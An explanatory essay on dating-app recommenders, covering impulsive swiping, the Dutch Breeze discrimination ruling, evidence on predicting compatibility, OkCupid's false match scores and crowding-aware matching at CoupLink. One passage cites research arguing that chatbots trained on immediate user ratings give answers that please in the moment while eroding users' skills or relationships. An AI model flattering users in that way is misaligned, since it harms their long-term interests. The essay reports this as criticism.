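Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest who empties a bowl of crisps may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A well-meaning host who refills it could be making things worse.

In their model, a user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item on the platform and could get W by spending that time elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q and has otherwise had enough. The impulsive self wants one more item with probability p, and when it does, the user continues even if the reflective self has had enough.

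An average session therefore contains 1/(1 − q) items that the reflective self wanted, followed by p/(1 − p) that it didn't. The first group brings a net benefit of v − W per item and the second a loss of W:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected net benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

For Ruth, we treat a batch of ten profiles as one item and set v to 1.5 and W to 1. The company tries three changes to the profiles it shows her.

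| | q | p | Profiles per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original app | 0.80 | 0 | 50 | 2.5 |
| More interesting profiles | 0.83 | 0 | 60 | 3.0 |
| More tempting profiles | 0.80 | 0.50 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Even more tempting profiles | 0.80 | 0.71 | 75 | 0 |

The second and third rows look identical in the app's data because Ruth goes through 60 profiles in each, but she is better off than before in one and has lost two-fifths of the benefit in the other. In the last row, her sessions are longest and she gets no benefit. If the company raises p slightly further, she stops using the app after months of rising use.

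The company in this model wants to help Ruth and makes no money from this, but it fails because it infers her wishes from how long she swipes. Kleinberg and colleagues allow that tempting content may also be more valuable, in which case some increase in p can leave the user better off. A platform needs evidence besides swiping time to tell whether tempting content is helping its users. For example, it could ask a sample of them the next day whether the session was worth their time.

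The model describes how long people continue, but a single like can be impulsive too. Ruth might like Mateusz's profile at midnight and not want to answer him in the morning. A system would count that as a success if it trained on likes, but not if it trained on replies.

The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues did not estimate how often dating-app users act on impulse. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about chatbots in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They argue that training chatbots on users' immediate ratings rewards answers that please in the moment, even when relying on the chatbot weakens people's skills or relationships over time.

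### Whether behaviour is more honest than a questionnaire

A defender of swipe data could reply that Ruth's questionnaire is less reliable than swipes. People can give answers that flatter them or that they think they should give, and they can misjudge what matters to them, as the 43-country study found with attractiveness. On this view, if someone asks for kindness but likes only good-looking people, their swipes show what they really want.

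Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences. A company that overrides people's choices in favor of what it thinks they really want could easily be wrong.

I think the defender is right about attraction, which is a reason to use behaviour to predict whom someone will like or agree to meet, but a much weaker reason to use it to predict a good relationship. Even a sincere swipe can be a judgment of a few photographs, made in a second or two, with no lasting consequences for the person making it.

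Behaviour is more informative when it requires money or commitment. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* that Breeze users see only a handful of profiles a day, pay for each match and face restrictions on backing out of a date. A like on Breeze is close to agreeing to meet, so it is less likely to be impulsive than a free swipe.

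### How likes become unequal exposure

Users' likes also reflect ethnic preferences. In all four of Bruch and Newman's cities, Asian women and white men had the highest average desirability scores. When Hitsch and colleagues removed same-race preferences from their model, it no longer reproduced the observed pattern of marriage within ethnic groups.

An algorithm can learn such patterns without any data on ethnicity. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which shows users the profiles that people with similar likes have liked. *Dating through the Filters* points out that if users' likes follow racial lines, this method will tend to group users by race and recommend accordingly.

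Ranking can then turn a moderate difference in likes into a large difference in exposure. Suppose an app predicts a 30% chance of a like for the average member of a majority group and 22% for the average member of a minority. Within each group, the predictions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. If the app shows only profiles with a predicted chance above 38%, it will show about 16% of the majority and 2% of the minority. A majority member is then about seven times as likely to be shown, although the average predicted chance of a like is only about 1.4 times as high for the majority.

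Exposure bias makes the gap hard to close. Members of the minority get fewer chances to earn likes, so the log contains less evidence that could raise their scores. Some will get discouraged and open the app less often, and a system that favours active users will then show their profiles even less.

### The Breeze decision

In a survey, some users of the dating app Breeze complained that they saw too little ethnic diversity, and the company's own check suggested that its algorithm was less likely to show dark-skinned users. Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, whether the law allowed it to intervene. It worried that raising dark-skinned users' chances might itself count as unlawful preferential treatment.

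In September 2023, the Institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm used profile texts and likes and had no access to ethnicity or photographs. But it did find indirect discrimination, in which a neutral method puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. It said that users may have ethnic preferences when they choose a date, but Breeze may not amplify them. Breeze was permitted to prevent this effect and, because it had offered no justification for it, was also obliged to. The Institute said this would not be preferential treatment, because the app would be introducing dark-skinned users "'only' as often as the other users", in the translation given by Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*.

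The decision is advisory, and De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the Institute accepted Breeze's suspicion without any statistics. They also think Breeze might have been able to defend its algorithm as an appropriate and necessary way to find people dates, a question the Institute left open. The decision supports the principle that equality law covers a dating app's ranking, but it isn't evidence of how large the disparity was.

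Equal treatment could be measured in several ways. Demographic parity requires the app to show the average member of each group equally often. Equity allows exposure in proportion to popularity, but that would build users' prejudices into the standard. A third standard compares only users who are alike in some respect, such as how active they are, but people may be inactive because the app rarely showed them to others.

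Breeze also had trouble measuring the problem because European data-protection law generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity. Breeze could ask users for consent, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems, but de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that dating apps do not count as high-risk. They suggest that Breeze reduce the algorithm's general tendency to over-recommend popular people, which requires no ethnic data. This change would remove only the part of the disparity that comes from popularity.

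### What Breeze did next

A year after the decision, Breeze's matchmaking researcher gave a talk on the company's efforts, *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)* (Crul, 2024), which described consulting experts and trying to audit the system without breaking privacy law. The published summary of the talk gives no results, and Breeze's current description of its recommender does not indicate whether dark-skinned users now appear as often as others.

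Breeze does describe some precautions. Users can join communities on the app, some of which relate to a nationality or ethnicity, and Breeze withholds each community's name and category from the algorithm to avoid introducing bias. However, if a user and a potential match share a community, the algorithm considers how often the user has liked its members, which Breeze acknowledges can still reflect the user's ethnic preferences. Breeze also guarantees that anyone who likes a profile will have their own profile shown to that person, which gives less popular users a way to be seen.

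Other features could work against them. New users mostly see generally popular profiles, so existing users' likes shape what newcomers see first. The algorithm also now uses photographs, which it could not access in 2023. PrivacyWeb's *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods, explains that an algorithm discriminates directly if one of its variables refers explicitly to a protected group. A numerical summary of someone's photographs makes no such reference but can easily contain information about their skin colour.

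## Predicting compatibility before two people meet

Swipes help an app predict whose profile a user will like. Some matchmaking companies also promise to identify strangers who will suit each other in person, which is harder. Because the two have never met, the company has to rely on what it knows about each of them separately.

### How attraction splits into three parts

Suppose Ruth and two other women, Aisha and Jo, meet the same three men and rate their desire for each man from 1 to 9.

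| | Mateusz | Imran | Callum | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Aisha | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Jo | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Average received | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Psychologists use a method called the social relations model to break each rating down:

rating = overall average + rater's general liking of others + rated person's popularity + pair-specific attraction

The ratings Ruth gives average 4, one point below the overall average, and Imran's popularity is average, so we would expect her to give him a 4. She gives him a 6. The extra two points are pair-specific attraction, which is how much more one person likes another than we would expect from the ratings the first usually gives and the second usually receives. By the same calculation, her pair-specific attraction to Mateusz is −1.

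Predicting how much Ruth likes people in general doesn't help a system choose between the men, because her general liking raises or lowers all her ratings together. Predicting popularity helps the system avoid men whom hardly anyone likes. But a system that could predict only popularity would recommend Mateusz to all three women, which is wrong for Ruth and adds to crowding. To introduce her to Imran instead, the system has to predict pair-specific attraction, which is the only one of the three predictions that justifies paying for a tailored match.

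### A hundred measures and a four-minute date

In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel tested whether questionnaires can predict each part. They used two rounds of speed dating, with 163 students in 2005 and 187 in 2007. Eastwick and Finkel had already found that stated preferences did not predict attraction in the 2005 group.

Before the event, each student spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, values, well-being, dating goals, traits and ideal partner. This produced 182 measures in 2005 and 112 in 2007. After every four-minute date, the students rated how much they liked the other person, how sexually attracted they were and how likely they were to say yes.

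Pair-specific attraction made up about 35% of the variation in desire, so there was plenty to predict. Popularity made up roughly 24%, and the rater's general liking of others roughly 13%. The rest was measurement error.

The researchers made their predictions with random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees. They trained each tree on a random selection of the data and tested it on the data left out. Random forests can also find combinations of traits that nobody thought to look for. For example, if extraverted men appealed mainly to women with low self-esteem, the method could detect that.

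| Share of variation predicted | Within one sample | Trained on 2005, tested on 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| General liking of others | 5–18% | 4% |
| Popularity | 18–27% | 7% |
| Men's pair-specific attraction | None | None |
| Women's pair-specific attraction | 1% at most | Less than 0.1% |

Students who rated themselves as attractive tended to be popular, and students' expectations of their own choosiness helped to predict how much they liked their dates. But the questionnaires did not predict who would especially like whom. All but one of the models for pair-specific attraction did worse than guessing the average for every pair.

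Joel and colleagues checked whether random forests are simply bad at this kind of problem. When they gave the method the students' impressions from after each date, such as whether they had felt chemistry, it predicted between 16% and 29% of pair-specific attraction. This is a generous test, since the students recorded those impressions at the same time as they rated their desire. The method also found patterns that the researchers had planted in artificial data.

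The study doesn't prove that pair-specific attraction is unpredictable. It might depend on many combinations of traits, each with an effect so small that researchers would need many thousands of participants to find it. The students were also alike in age and education. In a more varied group, some pair-specific attraction would be easy to predict, because 20-year-olds mostly prefer other 20-year-olds to people of 40, but a dating app's filters already deal with such differences. The questionnaires contained no photographs, voices or records of whom the students had liked before, all of which an app might have.

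### What the first few minutes add

*Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating*, a 2022 paper by Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues, based its predictions on how people felt just after a speed date. The 2017 study used only what people had said beforehand, so the two results don't conflict. Two of the 2022 paper's three data sets came from the same rounds of speed dating as the 2017 study, and the third came from an event at a Toronto comic convention. Together they covered more than 550 people and 6,600 dates.

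The researchers split each person's desire into the same three parts, then surveyed people about their matches for one to four months. The average correlation with later interest and contact was .22 for popularity and .15 for pair-specific attraction.

Popularity seems to prompt first contact, while pair-specific attraction, an unusual liking between two particular people, does more to keep them in touch. If a match was one standard deviation more popular, the odds of someone making first contact were 1.92 times as high, but the odds of the two spending time together or corresponding were only 1.15 times as high. For pair-specific attraction, the figures were 1.56 and 1.43. The other person's pair-specific attraction also raised the odds of spending time together or corresponding, by a factor of 1.47.

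Baxter and colleagues studied only pairs who had both said yes, and most of their measures concerned the following weeks, so they can't tell us which couples lasted. Their results do suggest that a service could learn something useful from a very short meeting. (Simulated dates between AI twins, language models that stand in for the users, are an attempt to get similar information without one.)

### Predicting satisfaction in couples

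Two people who feel little attraction at first might still make a happy couple, so a matching service could predict satisfaction well even if it predicts attraction poorly. To test this directly, researchers would question single people before they met, follow them into relationships, and check whether their answers predicted their satisfaction. In 2017 Joel and colleagues knew of no study that had done this. The best available evidence comes from people who were already in couples when researchers first questioned them.

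The largest such study is *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020). It combined 43 data sets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 couples whom researchers had followed for 14 months on average. The team again used random forests, this time to predict each person's satisfaction at the start and end of that period, and the change in between.

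| Information used | Satisfaction at the start |
|---|---|
| Own judgments of the relationship | 45% |
| Partner's judgments of the relationship | 15% |
| Own traits and circumstances | 19% |
| Partner's traits and circumstances | 5% |
| Both people's traits and circumstances | 21% |
| Everything together | 44% |

The most reliable predictors were people's judgments of the relationship itself, such as how committed their partner seemed, how much they appreciated their partner, and how often the two fought. Some of these judgments are close to measures of satisfaction itself. The researchers left out trust, intimacy, love and passion for this reason, but they included feeling lucky to have one's partner.

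A matchmaker can't use any of these judgments, because they don't exist until there is a relationship. It could use the traits of two single people, which together explained 21% of the variation in satisfaction at the start and 12% at the end. But nearly all of that came from a person's own traits. Someone who is depressed or generally dissatisfied with life tends to be less satisfied with their relationship too. Knowing this about Ruth would help a system predict how happy she will be with a partner, but not whether she would be happier with Imran or Callum.

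Adding the partner's traits raised the share of variation explained only from 19% to 21%. If particular combinations of people were especially happy, the improvement should have been noticeable. Change over time was even harder to predict, and no set of measures explained more than 5% of it.

The study included only couples who had already chosen each other. Badly suited pairs may have separated before researchers could recruit them, or never gotten together. The study therefore shows that matching on traits explains little about which existing couples are happier, but such matching might still help rule out badly suited pairs.

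A smaller study, *Machine learning meets partner matching* (Großmann, Hottung and Krohn-Grimberghe, 2019), got a stronger result. It used personality questionnaires to predict relationship quality four years later for 192 people in Germany, 55 of whom had separated by then. The model explained 37% of the variation in relationship quality. The researchers tested it only on people whose data they had not used to train it, and always kept both members of a couple together in either the training set or the test set.

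The result supports matching much less than it appears to. A person's own answers alone explained 33% of the variance and their partner's alone 7%, while measures of similarity added nothing. General personality explained 1%. Almost all the predictive power came from questions about how people feel and behave in close relationships, including their experience of past ones.

The participants were already in relationships when they answered, and half had been for more than three years. Someone unhappy with their partner may have described themselves as doubtful or disappointed in love, in which case answers that seemed to describe their personality would have reflected the state of the relationship. Großmann and colleagues accept that partners may already have influenced each other's answers, and say the model needs testing on people who meet after taking the questionnaire.

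### The 2012 critique

In *Online Dating* (2012), psychologists Finkel, Eastwick and three colleagues argued that matching sites promised too much. They found no compelling evidence that the sites' algorithms led to better relationships than other ways of meeting, and they doubted that any algorithm could do much better using only information collected before two people meet.

Their main argument is that matchmaking sites lack information they would need to predict how a relationship will turn out. The outcome depends on the two people's characteristics, how they treat each other, and what happens to them. A site can ask about characteristics, but it can't observe how two strangers will handle an argument or foresee that one of them will lose a job or fall seriously ill.

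They also argue that famous successes in predicting divorce are misleading. In 1992, one team reported predicting with 94% accuracy which couples would divorce within three years. But studies of this kind choose their formula after finding out who divorced, so it fits chance patterns in that sample. When the psychologists Richard Heyman and Amy Slep fitted a formula to half of a survey and applied it to the other half, its success in accounting for divorces fell from 65% to 21%.

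High accuracy can also be trivial to achieve. If 7% of couples divorce in a year, someone who predicts that nobody will divorce is right 93% of the time. On a dating site, almost every possible pair would fail, so an algorithm could nearly always be right by rejecting every pair. But customers want help finding the rare pair that would succeed.

Most matching sites relied on similarity. Finkel and colleagues cited national samples from Australia, Britain and Germany, with 23,250 people in all, in which a person's own personality explained about 6% of the variation in their satisfaction and their partner's explained 1% to 3%. Similarity between the two explained another 0.5%. The idea that opposites suit each other had even less support.

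Similarity may matter more for some attitudes than for others. Couples who agree about religion or who should do the housework tend to get on better. One study of more than 1,000 Chinese couples found that shared values explained over a quarter of the variation in satisfaction, but no other study had found an effect nearly as large. Matching people on broad matters also leaves a user with far too many candidates, since a Catholic graduate who wants another Catholic graduate still has thousands to choose from.

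According to the critique, a site could still usefully screen for people who tend to have worse relationships whoever their partner is. Questions about emotional stability or past substance abuse can help identify them, and eHarmony already turned away applicants it judged emotionally unhealthy. But even neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions and the best predictor among personality traits, generally explained less than 5% of the variation in relationship satisfaction over time. A screen this weak will exclude many people who would have been good partners, and it gives applicants a reason to lie.

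The claim that no algorithm could do much better goes further than the evidence, because nobody had run the study that would settle it. But later research has mostly favoured the critics. Eleven years later, Devenport, Davis-McCabe and Winter (2023) found in *A Critical Review of the Literature* that increasingly complex attempts to predict partner choice from people's preferences had still had only limited success.

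### How eHarmony replied

eHarmony answered the critics in person. The New York Times' *A Match Made in the Code* reported that its senior research scientist, Gian Gonzaga, went to the annual meeting of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology to defend the company's work. According to Time's *Match Point*, eHarmony presented findings that similarity in traits such as extroversion and intellect was important to a successful marriage, and not just having agreeable partners.

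The company could also cite an earlier study by two of its own employees, Carter and Buckwalter. It compared married couples who had met through an online matchmaking service with married couples who had met in other ways. Spouses who had met through the service were more similar to each other, and in both groups the more similar couples were better adjusted to their marriages.

Similarity scores can have the same flaw as raw scores for how well a partner fits someone's ideals. Two well-adjusted people may get a high similarity score only because both give typical answers, and they may be happy together because each is easy to live with. Researchers can correct for typical answers, but Finkel and colleagues found that studies had done so only sporadically.

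In July 2017 eHarmony advertised a "scientifically proven matching system" on the London Underground, and someone complained to Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, which examined the company's evidence. eHarmony said it had built its algorithm on data from more than 50,000 married couples in 23 countries, and submitted two published studies.

One study surveyed 19,131 married Americans. Those who had met through eHarmony reported the highest average satisfaction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another found that eHarmony couples had a significant advantage over couples who had met offline. However, its eHarmony couples had told the company about their engagement or marriage after it offered incentives to do so, and happy couples are more likely to come forward.

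Neither study showed what share of eHarmony's users had found lasting love, or how they would have fared without the site. The Advertising Standards Authority therefore ruled that the claim was misleading and told eHarmony to remove it. The company said it "respectfully disagrees", according to the BBC's *Dating website eHarmony's 'scientific' match ad banned*.

A company with millions of users could in principle detect effects too small to show up among a few hundred students. But outsiders would need to see the evidence, and in Scientific American's *The Scientific Flaws of Online Dating Sites*, the critics complained that the sites had not let scientists vet their claims. They had also described how to test the claims, by randomly assigning single people either to a matching service or to looking for a partner offline, but in 2012 they knew of no such trial.

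### OkCupid's false scores

A compatibility score might also work by suggestion. Finkel said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Q & A With Eli Finkel* that people might be more attracted to a match if they believed a scientific algorithm had chosen it.

OkCupid gives each pair of users a match percentage, based on how each person answers a set of questions and which answers they would accept from a partner. In a July 2014 blog post, *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, co-founder Christian Rudder revealed that the company had tested this percentage by showing some pairs a false one. It told some people with a 30% match that they were a 90% match, and told some with a 90% match that they were a 30% match. It then measured how often a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages.

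| | Shown as a 30% match | Shown as a 90% match |
|---|---|---|
| Really a 30% match | 10% | 17% |
| Really a 90% match | 16% | 20% |

Among OkCupid pairs who saw their true score, good matches (90%) were twice as likely as bad ones (30%) to have a conversation, at 20% against 10%. But when the site told bad matches that they were good ones, their rate rose to 17%. Among pairs shown the same score, the rate for good matches was six percentage points higher than for bad ones if the site showed 30%, and three points higher if it showed 90%. So the score did have some predictive value, but roughly half of its apparent success came from people believing it.

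Exchanging four messages is also very different from forming a relationship. Belief in a score might get two people talking, but the experiment doesn't show whether that belief would wear off over dinner or make them more patient with each other on a first date.

OkCupid told the users their correct scores afterwards, and Rudder defended the experiment by saying that every website experiments on its users. But these people came for advice about whom to date, and the company deliberately gave them bad advice, so some of them may have passed over a good match. A company can test its score without lying to anyone, by hiding the score from a random sample of pairs and checking whether it still predicts how they get on.

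### What a weak predictor can gain

Even a poor predictor may be worth using if there are many candidates. Suppose a system scores 20 men for Ruth and introduces her to the highest scorer. Let r be the correlation between the scores and the outcome she cares about, such as how satisfied she would be with each man after a year.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 will be 1.87 standard deviations above the average, on average. A man whose score is one standard deviation above average can be expected to have an outcome r standard deviations above average. Compared with picking one of the 20 at random, then:

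expected gain = 1.87 × r standard deviations

| Correlation (r) | Expected gain | An outcome at that level beats | Chance of picking the best of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% of men | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 57% of men | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 71% of men | 13% |
| 1 | 1.87 | 97% of men | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.1, Ruth would be unlikely to notice the difference, and the system would miss the best man 93% of the time. A company with a million users might still reasonably want that gain, since calculating a score takes almost no computing power, but it would be wrong to tell Ruth that the system had found her soulmate.

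The formula also gives a sense of what the research findings are worth. If similarity in personality explains 0.5% of the variation in satisfaction, its correlation is about .07 and the gain is 0.13 standard deviations. Popularity does better. The 2017 study predicted it in a new sample with a correlation of .26, for a gain of 0.49, but that gain comes from sending every woman to the same popular men. For pair-specific attraction, the questionnaires offered no gain at all. First impressions, with a correlation of .15, would give 0.28, but Ruth would have to go on 20 short dates to get it. (These gains are in different outcomes, so a larger one is not necessarily worth more to her.)

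Adding candidates brings diminishing returns. With 2,000 men instead of 20, the top score would be about 3.4 standard deviations above average, which would less than double the gain. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 would triple the gain.

The calculation assumes that the scores are linearly related to the outcome and that the 20 men are a random sample of the people on whom the company measured the correlation. If Ruth's filters have already removed the men who would score badly, the remaining men will be more alike and the correlation among them will probably be lower. The company must also have measured the correlation on people whose data it did not use to build the score, or the measured correlation will be too high.

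The least realistic assumption is that Ruth can have the man the system ranks first for her. He may not be interested in her, and the system may also have ranked him first for a hundred other women.

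## Recommending people who must both say yes

To match Ruth with someone, a system must predict whom she will like, whether those men would like her, and whether they have time to answer. It must combine the predictions about both people and avoid recommending the same few people to everyone.

### Two predictions, one score

Suppose a system predicts a 90% chance that Ruth would like Owen, but only a 10% chance that he would like her. With Sam, both chances are 40%. A designer could combine each pair of numbers in several ways:

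| | Ruth likes him | He likes Ruth | Arithmetic mean | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Sam | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The arithmetic mean ranks Owen first because Ruth's enthusiasm makes up for his indifference, although he would almost certainly turn her down. The other two rank Sam first because a low number on either side pulls the whole score down.

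The product, which Breeze uses, is the chance of a match if the two people decide independently. The harmonic mean of a and b, 2ab/(a + b), isn't a probability, but it also works for compatibility scores that aren't probabilities. RECON, a dating recommender that Luiz Pizzato and colleagues described in 2010, uses the harmonic mean. The two rules can rank people differently. If Owen's chance of liking Ruth were 0.2, the product would rank him above Sam (0.18 against 0.16), but the harmonic mean would still rank Sam higher (0.40 against 0.33) because Sam and Ruth are equally likely to like each other. An app meant to produce as many matches as possible should use the product.

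Independence is a reasonable assumption when neither person knows the other's answer. Some apps notify people when they get a like, which could change how they respond. On those apps, the second prediction should be the chance that the receiver likes the sender back after seeing the like.

Considering both people's interest can produce many more matches. In *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, Tomita and Yokoyama (2025) estimated like probabilities for 200 men and 200 women from their past behaviour on a Japanese dating platform, then simulated different recommenders. The expected number of matches rose from 60 when they ranked profiles by the viewer's interest alone to 106 when they ranked them by the product of both people's like probabilities.

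### Why good predictions cause crowding

Ranking by the product still builds each user's list separately. If Sam logs in every day and likes nearly everyone who likes him, he will be near the top of hundreds of women's lists. He can't talk to them all, so many of their likes and matches won't lead to a conversation. Men further down those lists get few views, even though some of them would have been glad to hear from those women.

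More accurate predictions don't prevent this kind of crowding and can make it worse, because a system that predicts with more confidence that Sam will answer will show him to more people. *MODE* (2026) tested several ranking methods in simulated markets and found that simple ones, including one based on reciprocal scores, produced fewer expected matches than its own method. The simple methods did especially badly when some people were much more popular than others.

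### A discount for busy people

The fullest study of crowding on a working app is *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* by Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026). They worked with CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that more than 1.5 million people have joined. Men send most of the first likes there.

CoupLink predicts four things from users' profiles and past activity, and multiplies them:

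P(match) = sender's login rate × sender's like rate × receiver's login rate × receiver's return-like rate

Suppose Imran has an 80% chance of logging in tomorrow and, if he does, a 50% chance of liking Aisha. She has a 50% chance of logging in over the following week and, if she sees his like, a 50% chance of returning it. The chance of a match is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%.

CoupLink's existing system recommended to each man the women most likely to match with him, with a few adjustments to limit crowding. Women who logged in often and readily returned likes appeared on a great many men's lists.

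To measure the cost, Sekiya and colleagues assumed that a woman who matches with several men on one day picks one of them at random to get to know better. They called this an effective match. If Aisha matches with X other men, the chance that she picks Imran is 1/(1 + X). Because many men each have a small chance of matching with her, X roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. The average of 1/(1 + X) is then:

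discount = (1 − e^(−μ))/μ

Here μ is the woman's expected number of matches that day. Suppose Imran could see either Aisha, who is very popular, or Jo, who is less so:

| | Chance of a match | Her expected matches (μ) | Discount | Chance of an effective match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | 0.10 | 3 | 0.317 | 0.032 |
| Jo | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.047 |

Imran is more likely to match with Aisha but more likely to have an effective match with Jo.

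Multiplying the discount by μ gives the woman's expected number of effective matches, 1 − e^(−μ), which cannot exceed one a day. Raising μ from zero to one adds 0.63 effective matches, while raising it from three to four adds only 0.03. A platform therefore gains much more by sending men to women who have few matches than to women who already have several.

Sekiya and colleagues assumed a random pick to keep the formula simple and don't claim that women choose at random. A woman with three matches would presumably choose the man she liked best. The discount leaves out the benefit of having that choice, so it probably overstates how much crowding harms popular women.

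### Capping expected matches

To limit crowding, the researchers then started from deferred acceptance, a procedure for pairing two groups. In this setting, it would cap the number of men's lists a woman could appear on. But a woman notices how many likes and matches she gets, not how many lists she is on, which she can't see, so the researchers capped her expected matches instead.

The procedure needs only one pass through the possible pairs, which makes it fast enough for a large app:

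1. Sort all the pairs from the highest chance of a match to the lowest.
2. Take each pair in turn, and put the woman on the man's list if he has a free place and she is below her cap.
3. If the pair would take her over the cap, show her to him only some of the time. If she has room for 0.04 more expected matches and his chance of a match is 0.10, he has a 40% chance of seeing her.

Sekiya and colleagues simulated this with CoupLink's predictions for about 8,000 men and 5,000 women in Kanto, the region around Tokyo. Each man's list had 65 places. The results are for one day:

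| How the system chose profiles | Matches per 10,000 men | Effective matches per 10,000 men | Women with at least one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance that he likes her | 401 | 241 | 3.4% |
| Highest chance of a match | 1,231 | 579 | 8.6% |
| CoupLink's existing system | 1,182 | 584 | 8.6% |
| Cap of 140 lists per woman | 1,033 | 605 | 9.0% |
| Cap of 1.5 expected matches per woman | 928 | 623 | 9.3% |

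Considering both people's preferences made by far the largest difference. Ranking by men's likes alone produced 46% more likes than ranking by the chance of a match, but only a third as many matches.

The cap on expected matches brought a smaller gain. Compared with the existing system, it raised effective matches by 7% but reduced total matches by 21%. It also lowered a man's chance of getting at least one match that day from 4.9% to 4.0%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a match with a very busy woman is worth, and the 7% gain assumes the value that the discount assigns to such a match.

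The best cap affected only a few women, because the average woman had 0.15 expected matches a day, a tenth of the limit. A tighter cap blocked promising pairs, and a looser one let crowding return.

### The experiment around Tokyo

CoupLink used the 1.5-match cap in Kanto for two weeks, starting on 13 January 2026. Kansai and Tokai, the regions that include Osaka and Nagoya, kept the old system. The researchers compared whole regions because users affect one another. If they had changed the recommendations for a random half of Tokyo's men, those men would have liked different women, which would have changed how women responded to the other men.

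They estimated the effect as the change in Kanto minus the change in the other two regions over the same period. As expected, the system predicted fewer total matches and more effective ones. Users' actual behaviour over the two weeks after each recommendation was less encouraging. Women each received about 0.26 more likes per day, but the chance of at least one match rose by an estimated 0.3 percentage points for women and fell by 0.1 points for men, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Messaging, if anything, fell slightly.

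Sekiya and colleagues traced this to a small group of women. They treated each woman's results on each day as one observation and looked at the 0.1% with the most extreme activity. Before the experiment, this group received 4.6% of all recommendations in Kanto. These women returned likes at exceptionally high rates, but their matches led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's did.

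When the researchers left out the top 0.1%, effective matches rose by 0.003 per man per day, which was statistically significant. The chance of at least one match rose by 0.5 percentage points for women and 0.2 points for men, though the evidence for these increases was weaker. The effect on messaging was zero.

This second result leaves out the most crowded women, who are the most likely to lose matches because the cap works by taking attention away from them. The researchers present it as a secondary analysis, and they got similar results when they excluded the top 0.5% or 1%. They also argue, reasonably, that the lost matches mattered little because so few led to a conversation. But the result describes only the other 99.9%, so it can't replace the missing average gain for everyone.

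The usual tests of statistical significance are also unreliable, as the researchers acknowledge, because only one region used the new system and there was only one combined comparison area. Nobody observed which matches became effective. The researchers calculated the number of effective matches by applying the same random-pick rule to each woman's matches, so an increase mostly means that more women had at least one match.

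### Choosing a few profiles a day

Other apps reduce crowding by showing each user only a few people. In *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022) studied a US dating company that shows each of its approximately 800,000 active users three to nine profiles a day. The set of profiles is called an assortment, a term from retail for the products a shop chooses to put on a limited shelf.

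They first asked whether getting matches makes people choosier. Comparing users who got more matches with those who got fewer couldn't answer this, because someone who has just met a person they like outside the app might get fewer matches and also like fewer profiles. But in May 2019 the company began showing users some old likes from people who had not logged in for more than 45 days. Users who liked those people back got an instant match. Some similar users also had old likes, but the app couldn't show them those likes for unrelated reasons, such as the sender having moved away.

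Rios and colleagues compared 6,412 users who saw such profiles with 8,398 who did not. They estimated that each extra match lowered a user's chance of liking a profile in the next session by 3.2% to 6.3%. The inactive people were unlikely to reply, but users did not yet know that. So the company's change increased matches but often gave users no one to talk to, and it made them less interested in people who were still active.

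The researchers then designed an algorithm that accounted for the chance of a mutual like, how often each person logged in, and the effect of current matches on later likes. It also showed people more profiles of users who had already liked them. The company tested it in Houston for a week in August 2020, with Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth as comparisons.

| | Likes, week before | Likes, test week | Matches, week before | Matches, test week |
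|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston (new algorithm) | 11,083 | 10,091 | 704 | 890 |
| Austin | 11,440 | 11,243 | 901 | 836 |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 15,067 | 14,796 | 1,113 | 1,168 |

After adjusting for the changes in the other two cities, Rios and colleagues estimated that the algorithm produced at least 27% more matches. Matches rose even though users sent fewer likes, because more of those likes went to people who returned them. The algorithm freely chose only 38% of the profiles users saw, and the company's own rules determined the rest.

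Some of the increase could have come from using up old, unanswered likes, in which case it would soon have faded. But 49% of Houston's matches that week came from likes users sent during the test, up from 38% the week before. That makes a lasting gain more plausible, though a week is too short to establish one.

### Limiting how many people users can choose

A platform can also limit how many likes or messages a user sends. Columbia Business School's *Can't Meet Anyone Online* describes a mathematical model in which Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria showed that such limits could make successful pairings more likely, even when suitable partners are scarce.

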